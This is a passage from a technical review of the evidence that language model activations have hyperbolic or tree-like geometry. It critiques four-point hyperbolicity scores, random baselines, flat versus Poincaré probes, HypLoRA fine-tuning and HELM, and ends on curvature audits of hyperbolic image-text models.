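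Model size made little difference. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the final-layer median by 0.029 in the general-purpose Qwen models and raised it by 0.035 in the mathematical ones. Models of similar size differed much more. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the lowest median, 0.429, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B the highest, 0.633. Training on code lowered the final-layer score for HumanEval from 0.676 to 0.438. In a follow-up on 50 programming prompts, the group found a similar gap in the activations for code the models had written themselves. The gap persisted with cosine distances and with centred activations.

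Every median in the paper's tables is above the maximum score possible in flat space, which suggests that the scores don't match the formula. These findings would be important if they did.

### The highest score that flat space allows

No four points in flat space of any dimension can score higher than the square's 0.293. The proof combines two inequalities that Dragomir and Nicas use for a closely related bound. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, so that S = p + q. These are the diagonals of a four-sided figure with sides a, b, c and d, in order. The other two sums are a + c and b + d, and M is the larger.

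Ptolemy's inequality limits the product of the diagonals:

pq ≤ ac + bd.

The quadrilateral inequality limits their squares:

p² + q² ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

In flat space, the right-hand side of the second inequality exceeds the left by four times the squared distance between the midpoints of the diagonals, so it can never be smaller. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives

(p + q)² ≤ (a + c)² + (b + d)² ≤ 2M².

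So S is at most √2 times M, and half the gap between them is at most (1 − 1/√2) × S/2. No distance exceeds the diameter, so S is at most twice the diameter. Therefore

δ_rel ≤ 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

Both inequalities also hold in hyperbolic space, so the same limit applies there. Dragomir and Nicas show that S is at most 2M for any distances that obey the triangle inequality, so the limit in that general case is 0.5.

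| Version of the score | Highest value in flat or hyperbolic space | Highest value for any distance |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 0.586 | 1 |

The *Atlas* medians of 0.995 therefore cannot be the statistic that its formula defines. An undocumented doubling would not explain them, since Euclidean distances would still limit the score to 0.586, which several of the final-layer medians also exceed. The values also conflict with the earlier measurements. The workshop paper's last-layer scores for LLaMA3-8B are between 0.12 and 0.13 after halving, whereas the *Atlas* has 0.405 to 0.448 for the instruction-tuned version. The models and prompts are not identical, but that seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference. The two papers also conflict on direction, with the embeddings more tree-like than the last layer in the workshop paper but less tree-like on three of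 the four datasets in the *Atlas* table.

The paper does not link to code that could show what the group computed, and the answer could reverse the conclusion. For example, if a program subtracted the smallest sum, rather than the second largest, from the largest, two tight clusters far apart would score close to 1, although their true score is close to 0. The differences between layers and between models may well reflect something real about the activations. But until the group explains the calculation, the figures cannot be interpreted, and the plateau cannot be used as evidence that middle layers are far from tree-like.

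Yang and colleagues describe values near 1 as a sign of "a non-hyperbolic, flat structure", but points in flat space cannot score above 0.586 on their doubled scale. Their sphere scores 0.99 because they measured distances along its surface. Measured that way, four equally spaced points on the equator are a quarter or a half turn apart and score exactly 1. With the straight-line distances that they used for the embeddings, the same four points form a square and score 0.586. The scores of 0.08 and 0.99 are therefore based on different kinds of distance.

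### Random points in many dimensions

A low score is weak evidence of tree-like structure, because unstructured points in a space with thousands of dimensions do not score much higher. Suppose each point's coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the distance between two such points averages about √(2 × 4,096), or 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. All pairs are therefore equally far apart to within about 1%.

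The three sums are then all close to 181, and the two largest differ by about 0.85 on average. For a set of a hundred points, the diameter is about 94. The average score is therefore 0.85/(2 × 94), or about 0.005 (0.009 when doubled). Even the largest score in a sample of 2,000 quadruples should be about 0.02 (0.04 when doubled).

In the study by Yang and colleagues, the token embeddings of the two LLaMA models with 4,096 dimensions scored between 0.06 and 0.10 on the doubled scale, so random points would look more tree-like than the embeddings do. Readers cannot see this because the paper's reference spaces include neither flat space nor random vectors. The workshop version did include points from a hyperbolic space, but they scored 0.14, which makes them less hyperbolic by this measure than the embeddings.

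Equally distant points fit a tree perfectly. The tree is a star, with a hub in the middle and each point at the end of its own spoke. For any four points, all three sums of paired distances are equal, so the two largest are equal, as a tree requires. But a star has no groups within groups, which is what people usually mean by a hierarchy.

Gilbert and Yim warn against inferring hyperbolic space from a low score, using random Gaussian points as an example. They compare the four-point measure with a test on triangles. In a tree, the shortest paths between three points overlap, so the triangle they form has no interior. Triangles between random points in flat space stay wide in any number of dimensions. If triangles are slim on average, the four-point score must be small on average, but the reverse does not hold. They prove a similar result for random networks in which every node has the same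 number of links. As these networks grow, the average δ stays small while typical triangles get fatter.

Yang and colleagues ran one check on their method. They used a small neural network to embed graphs of known hyperbolicity in flat space, and found that the scores before and after embedding were positively correlated. This suggests that the measure can detect differences already in the data. It does not show what a score of 0.08 means for a set of vectors that may have no tree-like structure.

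The baseline also depends on how activations are distributed, since real activations are not evenly spread over all their dimensions. A hundred random points that vary equally in only 100 dimensions have a largest score of about 0.12 over 2,000 quadruples, or 0.23 when doubled. The last-layer values in the workshop paper start at about 0.23. The rise from token embeddings to final activations could therefore occur only because the final activations vary mostly in fewer directions, without any loss of hierarchy.

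### A hierarchy in flat space

Points can also score low because they really are hierarchical, without any curvature. The flat tree of organisms from earlier, in which every edge has its own perpendicular direction, provides an example. Its four leaves are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The two plants are √2 apart, as are the two animals, and every plant is 2 from every animal. The sums are

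- flower to tree plus bird to fish: √2 + √2 = 2.83
- flower to bird plus tree to fish: 2 + 2 = 4
- flower to fish plus tree to bird: 2 + 2 = 4

The two largest are equal, so the score is exactly 0 in an ordinary Euclidean space.

With the three broader concepts included, the score is no longer zero, because plain distances in this embedding are the square roots of tree distances. The worst quadruples, such as "flower", "plant", "organism" and "bird", score 0.037. They would all score zero with squared distances.

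| Points | Halved score | Doubled score |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of a flat square | 0.293 | 0.586 |
| Random points, 4,096 dimensions, average | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Random points, 4,096 dimensions, largest of 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Random points, 100 dimensions, largest of 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Four leaves of the flat tree | 0 | 0 |
| All seven concepts of the flat tree, largest | 0.037 | 0.073 |
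| Token embeddings, Yang and colleagues | 0.03–0.06 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Last-layer activations, workshop paper | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23–0.34 |

A flat hierarchy of seven concepts would therefore produce a doubled score of 0.07, but so would an unstructured cloud with somewhat fewer than 4,096 effective dimensions. A low score alone cannot establish either hierarchy or hyperbolic space.

### Baselines that would make a score informative

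The most important baseline is a set of random vectors that matches the real ones in number, typical length and variance in each direction. Only the difference between the real score and this baseline could count as evidence of tree structure. A second baseline, the same model with random weights run on the same prompts, would show how much of the score comes from the architecture and the text. The *Atlas* mentions a control of this kind for one architecture and two datasets, but does not give its scores. Studies should also include points from a flat tree and from a hyperbolic space, using the same type of distance and number of samples as for the activations.

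In *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025) combine the four-point measure with two others. Ultrametricity requires the two longest sides of every triangle to be equal, and neighbour joining builds a tree from the distances and checks how well it fits. They report that embeddings satisfy these criteria to varying degrees, and that the degree correlates with performance on the models' tasks. But equally distant points would pass all three tests perfectly, so the two added measures don't fix this weakness of the four-point measure.

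The four-point measure ignores the smallest of the three sums, but including it would help. In a tree with real branches, the smallest sum is clearly smaller than the other two. For the four leaves, it is 2.83 and the other two are 4. A researcher can divide the gap between the two largest sums by the gap between the largest and the smallest. This ratio is 0 for the four leaves and averages about one half for random points in many dimensions, so it separates the two cases that the usual score confuses.

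Even strongly tree-like distances might not reflect a hierarchy of concepts. These studies measure distances between the tokens of a prompt, including "the", numbers and punctuation, and those distances could reflect grammar, position or topic. The four-point measure uses no labels, so swapping the vectors of "dog" and "the" would not change the score. To test for a conceptual hierarchy, a researcher could take sets of four words from WordNet with a known grouping, such as two plants and two animals. The researcher would then count how often the smallest of the three distance sums pairs the words correctly and compare that with the one-third success rate expected from guessing.

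Such a test would still not distinguish a flat hierarchy from a hyperbolic one. Measuring how δ changes as the set of points grows wider would help. In hyperbolic space, δ levels off, so the relative score falls towards zero. In the flat tree, making every branch four times as long doubles both δ and the diameter, so the relative score stays the same. This comparison needs points at widely different distances, which may be hard to find among activations that are all nearly equally far apart.

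## Linear probes against hyperbolic probes

The four-point measure uses whole activations, but a probe can learn which part of an activation encodes a hierarchy and measure distances only there. Researchers have built such probes with flat and with hyperbolic distances, and the hyperbolic ones usually score higher. Their higher scores are weaker evidence that the model's own geometry is curved than they seem, because a hyperbolic probe adds curvature itself.

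### The structural probe

The first distance probes looked for grammar rather than concepts. In a dependency tree, each word hangs from the word it modifies or completes. In "the dog barked", "the" hangs from "dog" and "dog" hangs from "barked". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for one matrix B that would make the distances between activations match the number of steps between words in such trees. They minimised

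Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where s runs over the sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between words i and j.

They squared the length because this consistently worked better. It works better because any tree can be embedded in flat space so that the squared distances between points equal the tree distances, as described earlier. For example, the tree distances in "the dog barked" are 1, 1 and 2, so the three words form a triangle with sides 1, 1 and √2 and a right angle at "dog". Coenen and colleagues applied the probe's matrix to BERT's activations for one sentence and plotted the result, which was much closer to this ideal embedding of the sentence's tree than to a random arrangement.

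To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning joined the words of each test sentence into the shortest possible network and counted how many of its links were in the true tree. BERT-large reached 82.5% at its 15th layer. Linking each word to its neighbour scored 48.9%. Vectors mixed at random by an untrained recurrent network scored 59.8%, so a good part of the score doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how far word order, depth in the tree and the predictability of each word influence such probes.

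Scores stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the activations have 768 or 1,024, so the tree takes up a small part of the space. The finding holds under any reversible linear change of coordinates, because B can be adjusted to compensate, so it provides no information about ordinary distances between unprocessed activations. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances can represent the presence of a grammatical link but not its type or direction.

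### The Poincaré probe

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, replaced the flat distance with a hyperbolic one. Their probe first applies a matrix P that reduces the activation to 64 numbers. It then moves the result v into the Poincaré ball by the exponential map,

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖,

which keeps the direction of v and compresses its length to less than 1. A second matrix, which Chen and colleagues call theoretically redundant, keeps the training numerically stable. The probe then measures the hyperbolic distance between two words and squares it, as Hewitt and Manning did.

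| Vectors | Links recovered, flat | Links recovered, Poincaré | Rank correlation of distances, flat | Rank correlation of distances, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, no context | 26.8% | 25.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word order only | 48.9% | 45.7% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
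| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% | 0.87 | 0.90 |

(ELMo is a recurrent language model from 2018.) The Poincaré probe did this with far fewer parameters, about 53,000 for BERT-base compared with 590,000 for the full flat probe. Its lead was largest when both probes had few dimensions, and neither improved much beyond 64. It also did better on longer sentences and on the types of link that tend to span more words. On the related task of finding the word at the root of the tree, it scored 91.3% on BERT-base and the flat probe scored 88.0%.

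Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature. Scores were best at about −1 and converged on those of the flat probe as the curvature approached zero.

### Where the lead could come from

These results are consistent with BERT storing syntax in a hyperbolic subspace, but Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that it does. The exponential map can place any set of vectors in the ball, whatever their original arrangement, so a higher score shows only that a linear map followed by this nonlinear function recovers the tree more accurately than a linear map alone.

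The function's effect on distance depends on direction. Two points on the same line through the centre end up exactly twice their flat distance apart, so the function only rescales distance along that line, even though it compresses the coordinates. Two points not on such a line end up more than twice their flat distance apart. For two perpendicular vectors of length 5, twice the flat distance is 14.1, but the hyperbolic distance is 19.3, close to the 20 of a route through the centre.

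The squaring further complicates the hyperbolic interpretation. In a hyperbolic embedding like Sarkar's, "the" and "barked" would be nearly twice as far from each other as either is from "dog". A Poincaré probe that fits the squared distances perfectly puts them only √2 times as far apart, with an angle of 82 degrees at "dog" instead of the flat probe's 90. So at short range, its embedding is a slightly curved version of the flat one. The curvature has more effect on distances between words many steps apart, which may be why the probe does better on long sentences.

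Two of Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the hyperbolic probe's advantage comes from the probe itself. They put a small trainable recurrent network in front of both probes and ran them on ELMo's context-free vectors, which contain no syntax, so any tree structure had to come from training on the labels. The hyperbolic probe recovered 74.1% of the links and the flat probe 68.4%, though the lead was larger on BERT-base and vanished on ELMo's first layer. The hyperbolic probe also did better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a task with almost no hierarchy, with 84.9% against 81.7% at BERT-base's ninth layer.

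They argue that the probe isn't just a more powerful parser, because it gains nothing on context-free vectors or bare word order. But even a more powerful parser might gain nothing on these inputs, because they contain so little to extract. Their comparison omits the randomly mixed vectors that scored 59.8% for Hewitt and Manning, which would be a harder test.

A flat probe can be nonlinear as well. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the matrix B and changed the distance to

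d² = 2 − 2 exp( −‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ² ).

This probe measures ordinary Euclidean distance after a nonlinear map into a flat space of infinitely many dimensions, and it has as many trainable parameters as the linear probe. On multilingual BERT it recovered more links than the linear probe in all six languages tested, with gains from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. Chen and colleagues' hyperbolic probe gained 2.6 to 4.2 points on ELMo and BERT. A nonlinear probe can therefore produce gains of that size without negative curvature.

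However, the match is incomplete, because White and colleagues' probe improved the rank correlation of distances in only three of the six languages, whereas the Poincaré probe improved it for every model. White and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling on d, which makes their probe insensitive to differences between distant words. Their formula for the linear baseline also omits the square, and if their code does too, the baseline was weaker than it should have been. The two papers use different models, languages and treebanks, so only a comparison on the same data could separate the effect of curvature from that of nonlinearity.

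Nonlinear probes may suit these models. White and colleagues show that when all the transformed vectors have the same length, the exponential in their formula has the same form as the one in BERT's attention. A model could use information in this form even if no linear probe found it.

### Late layers of a reasoning model

*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a short workshop paper at ICLR 2026, compares DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with Qwen2.5. *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, by the same author, specifies that the models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both have 28 layers and activations with 3,584 entries.

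The task used 1,000 templated logic problems from a dataset called PrOntoQA, each requiring a chain of one to five steps. Flat and hyperbolic probes with five output dimensions learned to predict differences in reasoning depth, and the author scored them by rank correlation with five-fold cross-validation. At the last layer the results were:

| Model | Flat probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
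| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 0.967 |

On the DeepSeek model, the flat probe scored about 0.97 up to layer 21. It fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and collapsed at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout.

The paper notes that reasoning depth is a one-dimensional scale, which fits equally well in either geometry, and infers that the difference must come from the model's representations. But the equal fit is at least as strong a reason to suspect a problem with the probes. If some direction in the activations tracks depth, a linear map can place the five depths along a line through the centre of the ball. Distances in the two geometries then differ only by a factor of two, which the map can correct by rescaling. So either the hyperbolic probe found a solution that depends on its nonlinearity, or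 the flat probe missed a solution available to it.

Training difficulties are a plausible cause. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that structural probes were sensitive to the learning rate and searched 20 values for each combination of model and task. The reasoning study also applies a rescaling step that caps distances in the ball, and the published account mentions no flat probe with an equivalent cap. The study's loss function squares the errors, so a few very large predicted distances could disrupt the flat probe but not the hyperbolic one. Ordinary regression of depth on the activations would be a quick check, because its best solution can be computed exactly, without a learning rate.

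The paper's explanation is that reasoning training compresses the final layer. Between layers 25 and 27, the average length of the DeepSeek activations fell from 1,333 to 782, and their effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8. Qwen still had 43.1 effective dimensions at the last layer. But 25.8 dimensions are more than enough for a scale that needs only one. Unusually long activations don't seem to explain the result either, because the variance of the lengths tripled but only reached 124, a standard deviation of about 11 around an average of 782.

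The sample may also be too small. Each fold leaves 800 problems for training. If each problem supplies one activation, there are fewer examples than entries in an activation, and a linear map could fit almost any labels. Cross-validation guards against pure memorisation, but templated problems resemble one another, and deeper ones are probably longer, so a probe could score well by using prompt length.

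The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training as intended, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen already specialised for mathematics. In a further experiment at the same last layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "Therefore" and "Wait", 0.468 on the final token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. These scores are hard to reconcile with the 0.967 from the main experiment, and the published account doesn't explain how they relate. The collapse of the flat probe is worth replicating, but so far it is poor evidence that reasoning models use hyperbolic space.

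### Linear maps from child to parent

None of these probes looks for a hierarchy of concepts. Masaki Sakata and colleagues do, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, and they use no distances at all. They start from a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and ask how the activation for "Japan" at a later layer depends on the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier one. A small change in one produces a change in the other, and a matrix of derivatives describes the relation. Averaging these matrices over many examples gives

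parent ≈ W · child + b.

Because W comes from the model's own computation, this method is less likely than a probe fitted to labels to find a relation that isn't in the model. Inverting W, keeping only its strongest components, maps each parent to a direction in the space of child activations. These directions are the concept vectors described earlier, which identify a name's parent. For a name with several tokens, the last token's activation represents the whole name.

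Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts the model already answered correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a linear classifier and 40% for averaging the children of each parent. When they shuffled the parent labels at test time, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. This control establishes the level of chance, but measuring how well the method could fit an arbitrary hierarchy would require shuffling the labels before fitting.

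Editing along these directions can also change what the model predicts. Subtracting the direction for France from the representation of "Paris" and adding the one for Germany should make the model prefer Germany. Such edits worked 56% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same length. However, recovering a concept's parent accurately doesn't guarantee that edits will work. In Qwen3 14B, the parents of organisms were recoverable with 80% accuracy, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time.

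Reading and steering worked best on Llama 3.1 8B when W kept 150 to 250 of its 4,096 components. A single map for all five domains still recovered 66% of parents, but its edits succeeded only 36% of the time. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and used it on another, reading accuracy often held up while steering success dropped sharply, and steering almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The directions that control the output therefore seem to lie in different subspaces for different domains. The concepts are arranged similarly overall within those subspaces, according to a comparison of how the points cluster at different scales.

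The hardest test was whether changing a parent also changes the grandparent. For example, changing the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco led Llama 3.1 8B to favour Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. When all three levels were supposed to change, edits to places succeeded 30% of the time for the direct parent, 56% for the grandparent and 63% for the level above. When higher levels were supposed to stay the same, they did so 85% of the time. The edits changed the continent more often than the country, so they may simply push the activation towards a region of the world. The model doesn't seem to find a new parent and then use it to work out the higher levels. Sakata and colleagues also say they haven't shown that changes propagate step by step.

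Some other relations are less linear. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found that inflection, such as singular to plural, is almost perfectly linear in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Relations of meaning and factual relations had substantially higher errors, especially when one word can pair with several others. The direction of the relation may explain some of the contrast with Sakata and colleagues' results. A linear map can return only one answer for each input, which is enough to get from a child to its only parent in their data, but not from a parent to its many children.

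### WordNet distances through a flat probe

Orhan and colleagues come closest to a structural probe for concepts. They trained Hewitt and Manning's probe, with 200 output dimensions, on path lengths between 35,352 WordNet nouns, and held out 20% of each category's members. The correlation between predicted and true distances rose from 0.12 in Pythia 70M to 0.29 in Pythia 1.4B and about 0.42 in Llama 2, where the 13-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. The same kind of probe reached 0.82 for grammar in Llama 2. Scores were highest in the middle layers.

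A correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the variation in WordNet distances unexplained. By the formula given earlier for random branch vectors, 200 flat dimensions can hold a tree of any shape with a typical error of about 10%, so the shortfall must have a cause other than lack of room in flat space. The activations may not contain the distances, a linear map may not be able to extract them, or the distances may be the wrong target. Orhan and colleagues suspect the target is wrong. Separating "dog" from "cat" precisely is useful to a model, but placing "dog" at an exact distance from "river" is much less so. A variant of the probe that rewards correct neighbours instead of exact distances recovered the shape of the hierarchy better.

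Spelling may account for a little of the score, since related nouns such as "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a word. On the spoken English nouns, a speech model trained only on French scored 0.13, while an equally large model trained on English scored 0.15. Orhan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the speech models' scores to sound. Text models could similarly benefit from shared words, though the larger ones score well above both of these speech models.

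### Designing a fair comparison

If a hyperbolic probe beats a flat one on concepts, its nonlinear readout recovers the hierarchy from fewer dimensions or with smaller errors. That would be useful to anyone building probes, but it would be evidence about the model's geometry only if the comparison ruled out other explanations for the hyperbolic probe's advantage.

The linear and hyperbolic probes should have the same matrix size, the same limits on distance and separately tuned learning rates, and both should be run with plain and with squared distances. *HPS*, an unreviewed code repository for probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, shows how to do this for categories. Its paired probes each learn a linear map and one reference point per category, and differ only in how they measure distance to those points. The hyperbolic probe was no better at assigning prompts to categories, but it was better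 at ranking related prompts close together. A researcher could therefore get opposite answers from the same activations by choosing a different score.

The comparison should include a third probe that is flat but nonlinear, with as many parameters as the hyperbolic probe. If it matches the hyperbolic probe, the gain over the linear probe comes from nonlinearity rather than curvature. These two probes should also be trained on labels from a random tree, made by shuffling WordNet's words among its nodes. Neither probe can predict held-out words in this tree, but their scores on the training words measure how easily each one memorises a hierarchy that the model doesn't have.

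The test words should come from whole branches of the hierarchy left out of the probes' training, as in Sakata and colleagues. If only scattered words are held out, as in Orhan and colleagues, a probe can place "poodle" by its similarity to "beagle" without having learned anything general about how the model arranges categories.

The remaining control is a synthetic tree whose geometry is known. A researcher could build vectors from the flat embedding with perpendicular branches, add noise with the same variance in each direction as real activations, and run all three probes on them. If the hyperbolic probe's advantage is as large on these vectors as on a language model's activations, its advantage on the model is no evidence of curvature.

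## Models built or tuned to use hyperbolic space

A hyperbolic probe adds curvature to activations that an ordinary model has already computed. Researchers can instead build the curvature into the model itself before training it. If such a model outperforms a flat one, hyperbolic operations may be useful in training, but this is not evidence that ordinary models are hyperbolic. The model may not even use the curvature, because its representations can stay within a region of hyperbolic space small enough to be almost flat. A 2026 audit of three families of image-and-text models found that all of them were in such a region.

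### Getting into and out of hyperbolic space

Neural networks add vectors and multiply them by matrices, and these operations can take a point outside hyperbolic space. Patil and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which relies on a pair of maps. One is the exponential map, which the Poincaré probe uses to move vectors into the ball. The other is its inverse, the logarithmic map:

log₀(x) = artanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

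A hyperbolic layer can use the logarithmic map to turn its points into ordinary vectors, multiply those vectors by a matrix, and use the exponential map to return the results to the ball.

This recipe achieves nothing in an existing language model, as Yang and colleagues point out. The model's activations are ordinary vectors to begin with, so they would have to go through the exponential map and then straight back through the logarithmic map. The two cancel, leaving an ordinary matrix multiplication. Yang and colleagues instead do the multiplication inside hyperbolic space, using a set of coordinates called the Lorentz model. Each point consists of an ordinary vector s and one extra number t, which must satisfy

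t² = ‖s‖² + K,

where the curvature is −1/K. A layer can multiply s by any matrix and then recalculate t, and the result is still a point in the space.

### Hyperbolic low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a large model by training relatively few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. HypLoRA, the hyperbolic version, maps x into hyperbolic space, multiplies its space coordinates s by BA, and recalculates its time coordinate t. It then maps the result back to flat space with the logarithmic map and adds it to Wx.

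Working through these steps shows that the hyperbolic correction points in exactly the same direction as BAx. Only its length differs:

length = √K · arsinh( (‖BAx‖/‖x‖) · sinh(‖x‖/√K) ).

If K is 1 and BA shrinks its input to a tenth of its length, an input of length 1 gets a correction of length 0.117 instead of LoRA's 0.1, and an input of length 3 gets 0.88 instead of 0.3. For given matrices, HypLoRA therefore multiplies LoRA's correction by a factor that depends on the lengths of the input and that correction.

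Yang and colleagues derive an approximate form of this multiplier, 1 + ‖x‖²/6K, and argue that it helps because more specific words have longer vectors. They observed this pattern in token embeddings, but HypLoRA is applied to the attention and feed-forward layers throughout the model. The models they tested rescale activations to a roughly standard length before those layers, so length there probably carries little information about how specific a word is.

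They fine-tuned six open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, and three of the six on commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | Arithmetic, LoRA | Arithmetic, HypLoRA | Commonsense, LoRA | Commonsense, HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7% | 44.4% | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0% | 51.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 68.6% | 71.2% | – | – |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9% | 74.2% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
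| Gemma3-4B | 73.7% | 77.8% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 88.3% | 85.2% | 87.0% |

HypLoRA scored higher than LoRA in all of the group's own runs, but an earlier published LoRA result for LLaMA-7B, 44.6%, is slightly higher than HypLoRA's. DoRA, a flat variant of LoRA, scored within 0.2 points of HypLoRA on Gemma-7B but 5.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B.

HypLoRA and LoRA trained almost the same number of parameters (0.7% of the total for LLaMA3-8B) and used almost the same memory. HypLoRA takes longer to run because of the extra maps. It also has a setting that LoRA lacks, the starting value of K, and the group tried two values. On Gemma3-4B, choosing the better one accounted for 2.0 of the 4.1 points gained on arithmetic.

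The group reports a single learning rate for all its fine-tuning. Because HypLoRA can lengthen the corrections, some of its advantage over LoRA could come from making larger changes to the model. LoRA might match those changes with a higher learning rate. A flat adapter that multiplies BAx by a learned function of the input's length would be a better control, but the published comparisons don't include one.

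Even a gain that survived this control would not show that the original activations were hyperbolic, because the comparison is between two ways of changing the same model. Yang and colleagues also found that final-layer activations had lower four-point scores after HypLoRA than after LoRA in all ten comparisons. They take this as a sign of preserved hierarchy, but these scores also lack a matched random baseline.

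### HELM and its mixture of curvatures

*HELM* (He, Anand and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch with hyperbolic operations in every layer. Their attention compares queries and keys by hyperbolic distance instead of dot product. The simpler version, HELM-D, has a curvature of −1 throughout. HELM-MiCE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the parallel subnetworks. Each subnetwork has its own curvature, initially between −0.1 and −2.0.

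He et al. chose several curvatures because they had measured a wide range of negative curvatures in graphs linking each token's final-layer vector to its nearest neighbours. They don't report the same measurement for random points.

The flat baselines used the LLaMA and DeepSeek-V3 designs with matching dimensions. Every model trained on the same English Wikipedia text, about 5 billion tokens, and then took five multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning:

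| Size and type | Flat baseline, average | HELM, average |
|---|---|---|
| 115 million parameters, single network | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 120 million parameters, experts | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, experts | 23.9% | 24.9% |

Random guessing would score about 24%, since one test has five options per question and the others have four. All three flat models scored slightly below that, and the best HELM model scored less than a point above it. The largest gain was on OpenbookQA, where the score rose from 23.4% to 27.4%, or 20 more correct answers out of 500. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a model can score a point or two above or below 25% just by choosing one answer letter more often than the others.

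The evidence for mixing curvatures is just as weak. A version of the 120-million-parameter model with every curvature fixed at −1 averaged 23.7%, half a percentage point below HELM-MiCE. According to He and colleagues, this version beat the flat baseline on all five tests, but their table shows it behind on MMLU, at 23.5% against 24.2%.

The hyperbolic models also used more compute, taking 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to train. At a billion parameters, the hyperbolic model took 72 hours and the flat one took 40 on the same machine. The flat model could have processed much more text if it had also trained for 72 hours. HELM shows that training a hyperbolic language model with a billion parameters is feasible, but these scores are too close to chance to show that it is better than a flat one.

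It is also unclear how much curvature HELM uses, because He and colleagues do not report how far from the origin its activations lie.

### How flat the trained models are

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, made this measurement for three families of vision-language models: MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. Like OpenAI's CLIP, which uses flat space, these models learn vectors for images and captions so that matching pairs end up close together. Their designers wanted general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. Each general concept has an entailment cone that opens away from the origin, and training penalises the model when a more specific item falls outside it. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP also learn from captioned regions of images, and PHyCLIP splits its representation across 64 hyperbolic spaces.

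The effect of curvature depends on the curvature and the length of the vectors together. For a space of curvature −c, Kim and colleagues calculate

u = √c · ‖s‖, distortion = u / arsinh(u).

A distortion of 1 means the space is locally flat. Distortion reaches 1.10 at u = 0.84 and 1.13 at u = 1. In seven released models, the largest u for any image tested was 0.37, which gives a distortion of 1.022. For MERU-B and HyCoCLIP-B, the typical hyperbolic distance between two embeddings was within 0.2% of the straight-line distance.

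A u of 0.37 corresponds to a distance of 0.36 from the origin in a space of curvature −1. A circle of that radius is only 2% longer than in the flat plane. In the earlier binary-tree example, Sarkar's construction needed every edge to be about 14 long. These models therefore gain almost none of the extra room that comes from hyperbolic space's exponential growth.

The released models had all reached the lowest curvature that their training code allowed, a c of 0.1, or had it as an average over PHyCLIP's spaces. To find out whether this limit was responsible, Kim and colleagues retrained the models on 13.1 million image–caption pairs, with the limit at 0.1 and then at 0.001. The results for the base-size models, averaged over three runs, were:

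| Model | c, usual limit | u, usual limit | c, lower limit | u, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU-B | 0.100 | 0.297 | 0.029 | 0.178 |
| HyCoCLIP-B | 0.100 | 0.202 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| PHyCLIP-B | 0.100 | 0.206 | 0.014 | 0.187 |

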